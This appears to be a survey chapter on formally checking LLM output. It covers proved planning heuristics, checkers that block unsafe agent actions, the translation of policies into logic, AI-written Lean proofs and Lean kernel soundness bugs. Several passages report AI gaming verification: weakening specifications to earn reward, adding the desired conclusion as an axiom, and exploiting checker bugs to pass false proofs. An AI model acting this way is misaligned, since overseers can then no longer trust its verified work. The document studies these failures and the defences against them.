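The programs vary in quality. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) covers planning that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. With heuristics written by either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, the planner solved 148 of 180 tasks, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no working program for five of the six domains. People at least notice this kind of failure before they rely on the program.

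Other researchers have the model write a complete planner for one domain. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to produce readable Python programs, at an average cost of $1.82 per domain. The programs scored 0.91 for plan quality, compared with 0.93 for the best general planners. Success on test tasks doesn't guarantee that such a program works on every task in its domain, and *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) looks for programs that come with a proof of this.

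### Optimal plans with a proof

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible. The standard way to guarantee the shortest plan is A\* search with an admissible heuristic, one that never overestimates the number of steps remaining. If the heuristic overestimates, the search may miss the shortest plan. Testing can't establish that a heuristic is admissible, because admissibility has to hold in every situation in every task.

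In Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues' *LeanPlan* (2026), a language model writes the heuristic and also proves it admissible in the proof assistant Lean. For lifts, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote this estimate:

2 × passengers waiting + passengers aboard + floors still to visit

Each floor counts once, and the current floor doesn't count. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 7, and another from 7 to 3. The estimate is 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan takes 7 steps, because the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice.

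The proof depends on two facts. The estimate is 0 when everyone has arrived, and no action lowers it by more than 1. A move reaches at most one of the floors on the list, boarding lowers a person's count from 2 to 1, and getting out lowers it from 1 to 0. So an estimate of 6 can't fall to 0 in fewer than 6 steps. The proof holds for buildings of any size, including ones much larger than those in the training tasks.

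Pereira and colleagues obtained a heuristic with a checked proof for each of the 13 domains they tried. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain. With five minutes per task, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, found 221. Much of this lead came from the spanner tasks, but LeanPlan was still ahead without them, by 209 to 191. On three domains invented for the study, which the model can't have seen in public training data, LeanPlan led by 67 to 51. Scorpion did better in four of the ten competition domains.

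The proofs rely on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it starts and rejects tasks that violate them. It rejected three of 1,170 test tasks, and the same kind of check exposed a faulty task in the competition's training set, which listed a tile as clear while a robot stood on it. LeanPlan can't certify that a task has no solution, and Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate PDDL model can still lead to an unsafe plan.

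This is a much better division of labour than asking a language model for the plan. The model does the laborious work that used to take an expert, and nobody has to trust it because Lean rejects faulty proofs. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) see a broader shift in the field towards planners written by language models.

### Checks on working agents

Most agents in use today have no PDDL model, but developers can still add a checker that blocks forbidden actions one at a time. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce what agents may do. In the result they call most consequential, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely.

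*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. The agents had to follow rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. In the version with the strictest checker, a copy of the same model compared each proposed action with the rules, and the agent could revise any action the checker rejected.

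| Model and setting | Tasks completed, no checker | Of all tasks, completed safely | Tasks completed, with checker | Of all tasks, completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a checker, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with one, so the table doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces safe success. In this study, blocking most bad actions did little to make the agents complete tasks properly, and it used 2 to 2.8 times as much text processing.

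One reason is that a task involves many actions. If an agent proposes ten forbidden actions and the checker has a 94% chance of stopping each, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through. Agents also rarely found an acceptable alternative after a rejection. Many violations involved information that the agent had made up instead of obtaining properly, and a language model reading the conversation can easily miss this. Sah and colleagues recommend ordinary code that checks where each piece of information came from. The 94% figure comes from one model in the shop, and larger models may recover from rejections much better.

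Another study in the review had a more encouraging result with Agent-C, a system that checks rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing its next action. Agent-C steers the model to a permitted alternative instead of only blocking the action. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that safety checks need not make an agent less useful if it has a permitted way to continue, which a planner with an explicit model is built to find.

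Neither result is firm. Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence for nine main claims in the field. They gave seven, including those about blocking and perfect compliance, the lowest rating, "very low", which they define to mean that the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. Each of the seven rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

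## 2022–2026: checking that a formal rule says what was meant

If somebody mistranslates a rule from English into logic, a checker will enforce the mistake, and a proof that the checker works correctly won't reveal it. LUNAR's builders faced this problem with database questions in the 1970s. The problem is more urgent now that language models can write formal rules, goals and theorems faster than people can read them.

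Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) dates the term to 2018 and says it originally meant turning written mathematics into a language that a proof assistant can check. The paper treats autoformalization as semantic parsing whose output must be in a language made for logical reasoning. Of the 81 papers it reviewed, 16 were about planning, and none of those used the term.

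### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the specification gap with a request to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order:

for every position i except the last, output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]

Under this specification, a verifier would accept a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. The specification also has to require each item to appear as often in the output as in the input. If it only required every input item to appear in the output, the program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

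Such gaps seem to be common. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark for verified programming whose makers read their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated. They also cite a system called AlphaVerus, whose developers found they had to search for trivial programs that satisfy a specification. Without such a search, a model rewarded for producing verified code will learn to weaken the specification.

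### Translating tasks into PDDL

In their survey of agent safety, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL were semantically correct. The lower figure is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and comes from *Planetarium* by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). They gave models an English description of a task and asked for a PDDL file with the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planner could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files and find a plan for 94.4%, so most of the files worked in the planner but described the wrong task.

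Suppose someone tells the office agent to send the budget and the forecast, neither of which has approval yet. If the model's file lists both as approved, the planner will find a plan that sends them immediately. The plan validator will accept it, because every precondition holds in the file.

Newer results are much better, though on an easier task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The models got between 92% and 96% of 90 goals right. They had to write only the goal. An expert had written the action file, and a program can read the starting state from the video games that the researchers' company tests. In the same way, a program could read the starting state from the office's register,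 which would prevent the mistake with the two reports.

Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed with the facts in the action file, so the models should have refused them. Most of the errors were about whether to refuse. Each model wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests, which is the more dangerous error because the planner then pursues something nobody asked for. This error was much more common before the researchers added reasons why a goal might be inexpressible to the prompt. The models are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better.

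This accuracy is hard to measure because many different files can describe the same task. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that decides whether two files are equivalent, but *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that their benchmark covers only three domains. Balyo and colleagues had a PDDL expert review every goal that didn't exactly match a reference answer.

### One sentence, several formulas

Rules have the same problem. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) show in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that even an unambiguous idea can have several correct formulas, depending on what the writer chooses to represent. The office could use ApprovedByPartner(f), which means only that some partner approved file f, or Approves(p, f), which also identifies the partner. Both express the present rule, but only the second can support a later rule requiring a tax partner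 to approve tax files.

Brunello and colleagues also stress that a symbol's name doesn't determine its meaning. If the office's software records Approves(p, f) whenever a partner opens a file, the gate will release unapproved files even if the formula translates the English sentence perfectly, so comparing the two can't reveal the problem.

### FOL-Proof, step by step

Clark and Katz built FOL-Proof to check a model's formula without relying on another language model's opinion. It works as follows:

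1. A language model translates an English sentence into logic. FOL-Proof checks that the formula is well formed.
2. The English Resource Grammar analyses the same sentence without seeing the formula. Another program lists the possible scopes of words like "every" and "a".
3. A fixed set of rules turns each reading into a formula, skipping any reading it can't handle.
4. A solver compares the model's formula with each of these. It looks for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If there is no such situation, the two are equivalent.
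5. FOL-Proof certifies the model's formula if it matches any reading. It rejects the formula if the search was complete and nothing matched, and otherwise abstains.

With the office rule simplified to "a partner approves every file", the results should look like this:

| Model's formula | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ∀f [ File(f) → ∃p ( Partner(p) ∧ Approves(p, f) ) ] | Certified | Each file needs some partner |
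| ∃p [ Partner(p) ∧ ∀f ( File(f) → Approves(p, f) ) ] | Certified | One partner must approve them all |
| ∀f ∃p [ File(f) ∧ Partner(p) ∧ Approves(p, f) ] | Rejected | It says that everything in the world is a file |

To reject the last formula, the solver could use an office with one partner and one file that the partner has approved. Both readings of the sentence are true there, but the formula is false because the partner isn't a file.

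The second verdict is a problem because the firm means the first reading. A certificate shows that a formula is a permitted reading of the sentence, not that it is the intended one. Clark and Katz found 52 cases in which FOL-Proof certified a formula that differed from the reference answer, all for this reason. Forty-two involved sentences of the form "As are not B". For "client files are not public", FOL-Proof would also certify the reading "not all client files are public", which allows the firm to publish every file but one. Clark and Katz say that accuracy on the two affected test sets would be 100% if these cases counted as genuine ambiguity, but counting them that way seems too generous for a safety rule.

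### How often FOL-Proof abstained

Apart from these cases, FOL-Proof was very accurate. It agreed with the reference answers between 99.7% and 100% of the time on formulas that language models wrote for four test sets. On 2,000 longer sentences, half of them paired with a subtly wrong formula, it classified every pair correctly. The best language model judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but caught only 49.9% of the wrong ones. However, the judges were small models from 2024, so this comparison is weak evidence of how a leading model would do.

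The drawback was limited coverage. Clark and Katz gave FOL-Proof correct formulas for 8,049 sentences from the ProofWriter test set, which uses simple, artificial sentences about things like otters admiring cranes. It certified 77.8% and abstained on the other 22.2%, either because its rules didn't cover a construction in the sentence or because the sentence had too many possible analyses to search. It certified every correct formula on the other three test sets, but the researchers wrote one of those sets themselves from a small grammar of their own. The 100% agreement on ProofWriter also covers only sentences that FOL-Proof's rules could handle.

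Abstentions add up when a task needs several sentences. If FOL-Proof abstained independently on 22% of sentences, it would get through a five-sentence policy without abstaining less than 30% of the time. Clark and Katz also used it on logic puzzles, where the system answered a question only if every formula involved had a certificate. All the answers were correct, but the system answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions on three test sets, partly because the small models often wrote wrong formulas. When the system could fall back on uncertified formulas, it answered 90% of the ProofWriter questions and got 12% of those wrong.

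Real policies would probably cause far more abstentions. FOL-Proof's standard rules exclude words like "must" and "may", most statements about time, and many relative clauses. The firm's rule, "Every client file must have a partner's approval before it is sent", contains both "must" and "before", so FOL-Proof would probably abstain on it. It also doesn't recognise synonyms, so it wouldn't certify a correct formula that used "Authorises" for "approves".

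A rejection can help the model correct itself. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected formulas and gave the model up to three more attempts at each. When they told it only to try again, 4.8% of the formulas were certified, compared with 22.8% when they gave it a short diagnosis of the error and 62.6% when they showed it the grammar's own formulas. The last figure is weaker evidence of self-correction than it seems, because the model could copy a formula it had been shown, and FOL-Proof chose which ones to show by their similarity to the model's mistake.

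### Translating the rule back

Amster and colleagues' tool, also called claimcheck, handles a wider range of specifications because it uses language models for the whole check. One model translates the formal text into plain English without access to the original request. Another compares that translation with the request and checks whether they mean the same thing.

Suppose the formula for the office rule has lost the condition that approval comes first:

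∀f ∀t [ Sent(f, t) → ∃p ∃s ( Partner(p) ∧ Approved(p, f, s) ) ]

The translator might write "if a file is sent, a partner approves it at some time". The judge would then flag the mismatch with the request, which required approval "before it is sent". A translator given the request might add "before" even though the formal rule lacks it, hiding the error. When Amster and colleagues gave the translator the request, the judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications.

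They tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts. The formal texts were program specifications in Dafny and theorem statements in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). About a third of the pairs contained harmless rewordings, so a judge couldn't score well just by spotting edited text. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful texts the judge accepted and the percentage of faulty ones it rejected, so guessing would give 50.

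| Judge and method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewordings and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, sees both texts, with the list | 95.6 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with claimcheck | 95.2 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 95.3 |

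Most of claimcheck's gain with Claude came from accepting more of the faithful texts. On Lean, it caught 88.4% of the faulty texts, compared with 95.9% for the single judge with the list. This could be a bad trade for a safety rule, because letting a faulty rule take effect is worse than having someone recheck a faithful one.

Claimcheck made almost no difference with Gemini, the strongest of the four judges. The test used a weaker version of the tool, in which the judge also sees the formal text, so the better version might have helped a little. But Gemini had little room to improve, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger. In an older comparison that Amster and colleagues cite, which used DeepSeek-V3 on Lean statements, translating back did clearly worse than asking the model directly.

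### Whether independent checks will stay useful

These results suggest that translating a rule back into natural language helps mainly when the judge reads formal text badly. The advantage should mostly disappear as models get better at reading formal text. But a strong model may still be unable to check its own translations, because whatever led it to misread the request may also lead it to approve the misreading.

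*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such repeated errors. They asked a model 30 times to specify a function that finds the last place where a list of numbers decreases, or returns −1 if there is none. Only five answers were correct. Eight made the same mistake, allowing −1 even when the list did decrease, so a vote among the answers would have chosen that mistake.

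To fix this, they have the model write the specification in two formal languages designed so that the same idea must be written differently in each. They accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and 42.9% on another. They used fairly small models, so the gain might shrink with larger ones, as claimcheck's did.

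FOL-Proof's independence seems more durable. Its grammar also makes mistakes, but they are odd readings of "not" and "every" rather than the mistakes a language model makes. No amount of training on a reward would make the grammar accept a weakened rule. Anyone can also rerun the solver on a certificate. But this kind of check works on only a small part of English.

### When a checked proof differs from the written one

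Mathematicians have a related dispute about proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a proof accepted by Lean need not match the written proof it is meant to translate. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument relied on a false factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. GPT-6 Astra returned a Lean proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof even though the original argument was wrong.

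Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method.

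Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The weaker estimate is evidently strong enough, since the Lean code uses it to prove the theorem. But the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper or reuse its four-derivative estimate, which the Lean code doesn't prove.

Bastounis and colleagues point out that if a model translated the Lean proof back into English to replace the paper, somebody would have to check that translation. They are right, and claimcheck's scores suggest that such checks catch many errors but not all. Still, this would be a smaller problem than having no correct proof.

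They also argue that faithful translation is impossible in general. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number with some property, without showing that any number has it, and then makes a trivial statement about 1/(n + 1). If no such number exists, the statement is meaningless and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. But a common Lean function returns 0 in that case, so Lean would accept a translation. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can decide in every case whether such a number exists. Like the result about verifying neural networks, this one concerns the worst case. It applies equally to people who follow fixed rules, and it doesn't rule out a translator that refuses whenever it is unsure.

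In their most worrying example, the theorems themselves were wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Experienced Lean users quickly objected, and one reported that none of the statements in one book were accurate, although Meta had counted 56% of them as done. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. For the office gate, a wrong statement is the error to worry about, because the firm doesn't care how the proof goes as long as it proves the approval rule.

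### From written policy to enforced formula

Companies already want to turn written policies into formulas that software enforces. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) of Amazon Web Services start from the observation that such a formula doesn't have to match the policy exactly. It must be at least as strict as the policy if a company enforces it, and must guarantee no more than the policy does if a customer relies on it.

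Their method has a language model write several candidate formulas, and a solver arranges them by strictness. For the office rule, the candidates might be:

- **A:** A partner approved the current version before it was sent.
- **B:** A partner approved some version before the file was sent.
- **C:** Somebody approved some version before the file was sent.

Anything that satisfies A also satisfies B, and anything that satisfies B also satisfies C. Once a language model has confirmed that A is strict enough, the program queries it about only the extra cases that B would allow, which are files that somebody edited after approval. If the model answers that sending these could break the rule, the program stops and enforces A.

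If the model wrongly refuses a step, the gate is stricter than necessary, but if it wrongly accepts one, the gate may let a violation through. Acar and Goldweber proved, and checked in Lean, that the chosen formula is safe to enforce as long as the model never wrongly accepts a step. The proof can't show that a real model meets this condition.

The method can also identify what the policy leaves open. If the model can't determine whether edited files comply with the rule, the program produces a formula describing exactly those files, so somebody can ask the partners about them. This is much more useful than a general warning that the rule is ambiguous.

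Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security policies for Amazon's cloud services. Experts judged the chosen formula safe in all 20 cases they reviewed, while choosing the most common formula was unsafe in 25% of them. With only 20 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Asking the same model about each formula as a whole also led to an unsafe choice in 25% of cases, so the narrower questions seem to have helped a lot. On another 152 policies, the researchers used a language model to flag suspicious choices and confirmed by hand that three were too weak. There may be more among the ones it didn't flag. Because the tests used a fixed set of policies, they don't show how often the formulas would block legitimate requests or let bad ones through on a live system.

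## 2024–2026: proofs written by AI and what they guarantee

Once a firm has a formula specifying what its mail gate must do, somebody still has to prove that the gate's code satisfies it. The proof used to be the expensive part. For the operating-system kernel seL4, it took about nine times as much labour as the kernel itself. By late 2026, AI models could write proofs about short programs for roughly a dollar each. Large projects were still harder to verify, and neural networks were much harder than those.

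### Why the author doesn't matter

A formal proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. Similarly, if a stranger says that 2,279 is not prime because it equals 43 × 53, anyone can confirm this by multiplying. A formal proof has more steps, but in Lean, the proof assistant behind most of this work, a small kernel like Coq's checks every one. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and however many attempts it took.

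This suits language models well, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and returns an error message. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many results in computer science had depended on it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a Lean-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. By the end of that month, four systems had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formal proofs in mathematics. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, cost an average of $0.56 per problem.

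### From a quarter of the tasks to nearly all

Proofs about programs lagged behind for a while. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on "vericoding", which means writing a program from a formal specification along with a proof that the program meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus have solvers that fill in many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the model has to write more of them itself.

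The low Lean score depended heavily on the test procedure. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeated 423 of the Lean tasks. With five tries and no reasoning beforehand, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. When GPT-5.4 could reason, search for existing theorems and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty.

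VeriContest is a set of about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust. When it came out in May 2026, the best model proved 13.95% of the given programs correct on its first attempt. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from the problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

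Their company makes the verifier, and they allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But 71% of the proofs passed on the first check. With Verus, the benchmark's own verifier, Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems that have the longest reference proofs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the model.

Proving single theorems inside existing software projects is close to solved too. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 such tasks in Lean. Whole projects are harder. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues gave agents 90 minutes per project to write the code for 43 multi-file projects and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only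 27 projects. Most of the remaining specifications needed a shared set of lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove the main ones) that the agent never found.

*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on this difficulty. It took Rust projects with finished proofs and removed the supporting lemmas in stages, so each theorem became a series of levels. At the last level, the agent had the program and its specification but none of the original lemmas. With a budget of $5 per attempt, the strongest agent solved the last level for 52 of 60 theorems but reliably solved only 35% of all levels. Its failures were concentrated in the theorems with the most supporting lemmas, and a single theorem can have hundreds of levels. Long proofs like seL4's are therefore still a problem at that budget, though a larger one might help.

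### What "verified" can leave out

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran another team's vericoding method with Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple Python tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had no statement about their results to prove and checked only more basic properties, such as termination. Just 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

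Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting the verifier's acceptance rate as if it measured correctness, not the method itself, which was designed to check sample results when the program runs. Their own system requires a link to a specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

People write faulty specifications as well. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), AI agents examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 hand-written Lean specifications, and found arguable errors in 80 of them. CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Where the specification was sound, the best agent succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. For these short programs, the specification is now a more likely source of error than the proof.

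A specification can also describe the right answer but leave out something else users need. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent wrote verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, but only six passed the contest's tests. Forty-four were too slow and two used too much memory. These failures don't contradict the proofs, because the specifications didn't cover speed or memory.

### lean-zip, a verified compression program

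The C library zlib compresses data for a great many programs. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, converted it to Lean, got it through a test suite and proved that it restores its input. In June, a presentation by Lean (2026) gave the main theorem in a form that amounts to this:

for all data, levels and limits: if size(data) ≤ limit, then decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data

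The level sets how hard to compress the data, and the limit is the largest output the user will accept. An earlier version, printed in kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers*, covered only data below one gigabyte, though that still includes more possible files than any amount of testing could cover.

The theorem is still weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't guarantee that the output is smaller or that other programs can read it. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor never produced.

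The blog's author had a Claude agent look for bugs over a weekend, using more than 105 million automatically generated test runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The release notes in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* list several memory errors in the C version, one of which could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. This comparison makes the proof look more useful than it was, because Lean, like other memory-safe languages, prevents most such errors without any theorem.

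The agent found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover, according to a finding quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. The other let an attacker exhaust the computer's memory through the archive reader. A discussion on Hacker News notes that nobody had verified the archive reader.

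| Part | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Decompression restores compressed data | A proof for every input within the limit |
| The archive reader | Tests only; it had a bug |
| Lean's runtime | Trust; it had a bug |
| Lean's compiler, the operating system and the hardware | Trust |

People also had to decide that this was the theorem worth proving, and such decisions can take a lot of work. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct reports that its staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until people could read them. Claude sometimes replaced "for every … there is" with "there is … for every", which is like confusing "every file has a partner's approval" with "one partner approved every file". It also defined attackers that were weaker than real ones. Succinct now recommends that people write these definitions by hand and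 leave the proofs to the model.

### Tests for AI-written Lean code

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to assess such work in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first step is to check that the Lean statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

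An expert spots this mistake at once. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, is much harder to check. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. In October 2026 OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

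The next test is whether the code compiles. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He could confirm that it compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few people have the equipment to check a proof of this size.

An AI can cheat and still produce code that compiles, for example by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved, Ye and colleagues' graders rejected 14% for some form of cheating. Comparator, a tool listed on Reservoir, guards against this. A person writes a file containing the theorem without a proof, and the AI supplies a second file with the proof. Comparator checks that the theorem is the same in both and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can also run a second kernel,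 nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently.

Such a tool is necessary because a check mark on the screen doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct. The "proof" exploited a flaw in a function that cuts out part of a text. The kernel did not have this flaw.

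### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate proof checker for Lean, both accepted it, but it was not a valid proof.

The bug concerned data types that users define in terms of other data types. Some definitions include an unused parameter, and the kernel failed to check what users put there. A release note from Lean (2026) says that a malicious program could use this to get a proof of "False" accepted. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would "prove" that a faulty mail gate meets its specification, and Comparator alone would not have prevented this.

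Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "False" and reported it. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. A second kernel is excellent protection against honest mistakes, because a mistake is very unlikely to trigger a different bug in each kernel, but it is weaker protection against an author who looks for those bugs. According to Lean's release notes, both kernels also accepted a false proof that exploited another bug, although the developers believe a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

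People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions. AI is helping to find such bugs. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug that July. According to Lean, that bug did not affect Comparator.

Anyone who read the proof could see that Kumar's trick was cheating. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether, within a year, a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. Rewarding a model for accepted proofs encourages it to search for such a proof. Still, the remedy is easy, because after each fix a computer can recheck every old proof without anyone reading it.

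### Proofs about the network itself

All these proofs concern ordinary code, which may be written by an AI or surround one, as the office gate does. Progress on proofs about the AI's own network has been much slower.

Researchers compare neural-network verifiers in an annual contest called VNN-COMP. In 2025, the program α,β-CROWN won for the fifth year in a row. It computes a range of possible values for each neuron, tighter than interval arithmetic would give, and splits neurons into cases where the ranges are too wide. Reluplex handled 300 neurons in 2017. Since 2022, the contest's benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

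That number is less impressive than it looks, because a network of any size is easier to check when almost all of its input stays fixed. The VGG-16 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values slightly. Benchmark networks that use attention, the central mechanism in language models, have been far smaller. The attention-based image classifiers added to the contest in 2023 have fewer than 100,000 parameters.

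Most of the properties are of the kind Reluplex could check, such as local robustness or limits on the output. Other tasks involve checking whether a controller keeps a machine stable or whether a network that looks up database records stays within its allowed error, but none of the properties is similar to giving honest advice.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how often a whole network is right. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them and counting the right answers proves its accuracy. This method is hopeless for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten words.

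A compact proof saves work by using an explanation of how the network operates. These networks give the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The last number also matters because the network produces its answer at that position. One of the proofs therefore considers only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one distracting number, which gives at most 64³ (about 262,000) cases. If the right answer scores highest in the worst case for a combination, it scores highest for every input the combination covers.

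The proof counts every input it can't settle as an error, so it gives a lower bound on accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. Compact proofs are therefore a good test of an explanation, because a vague or wrong one yields a loose bound even if it sounds convincing.

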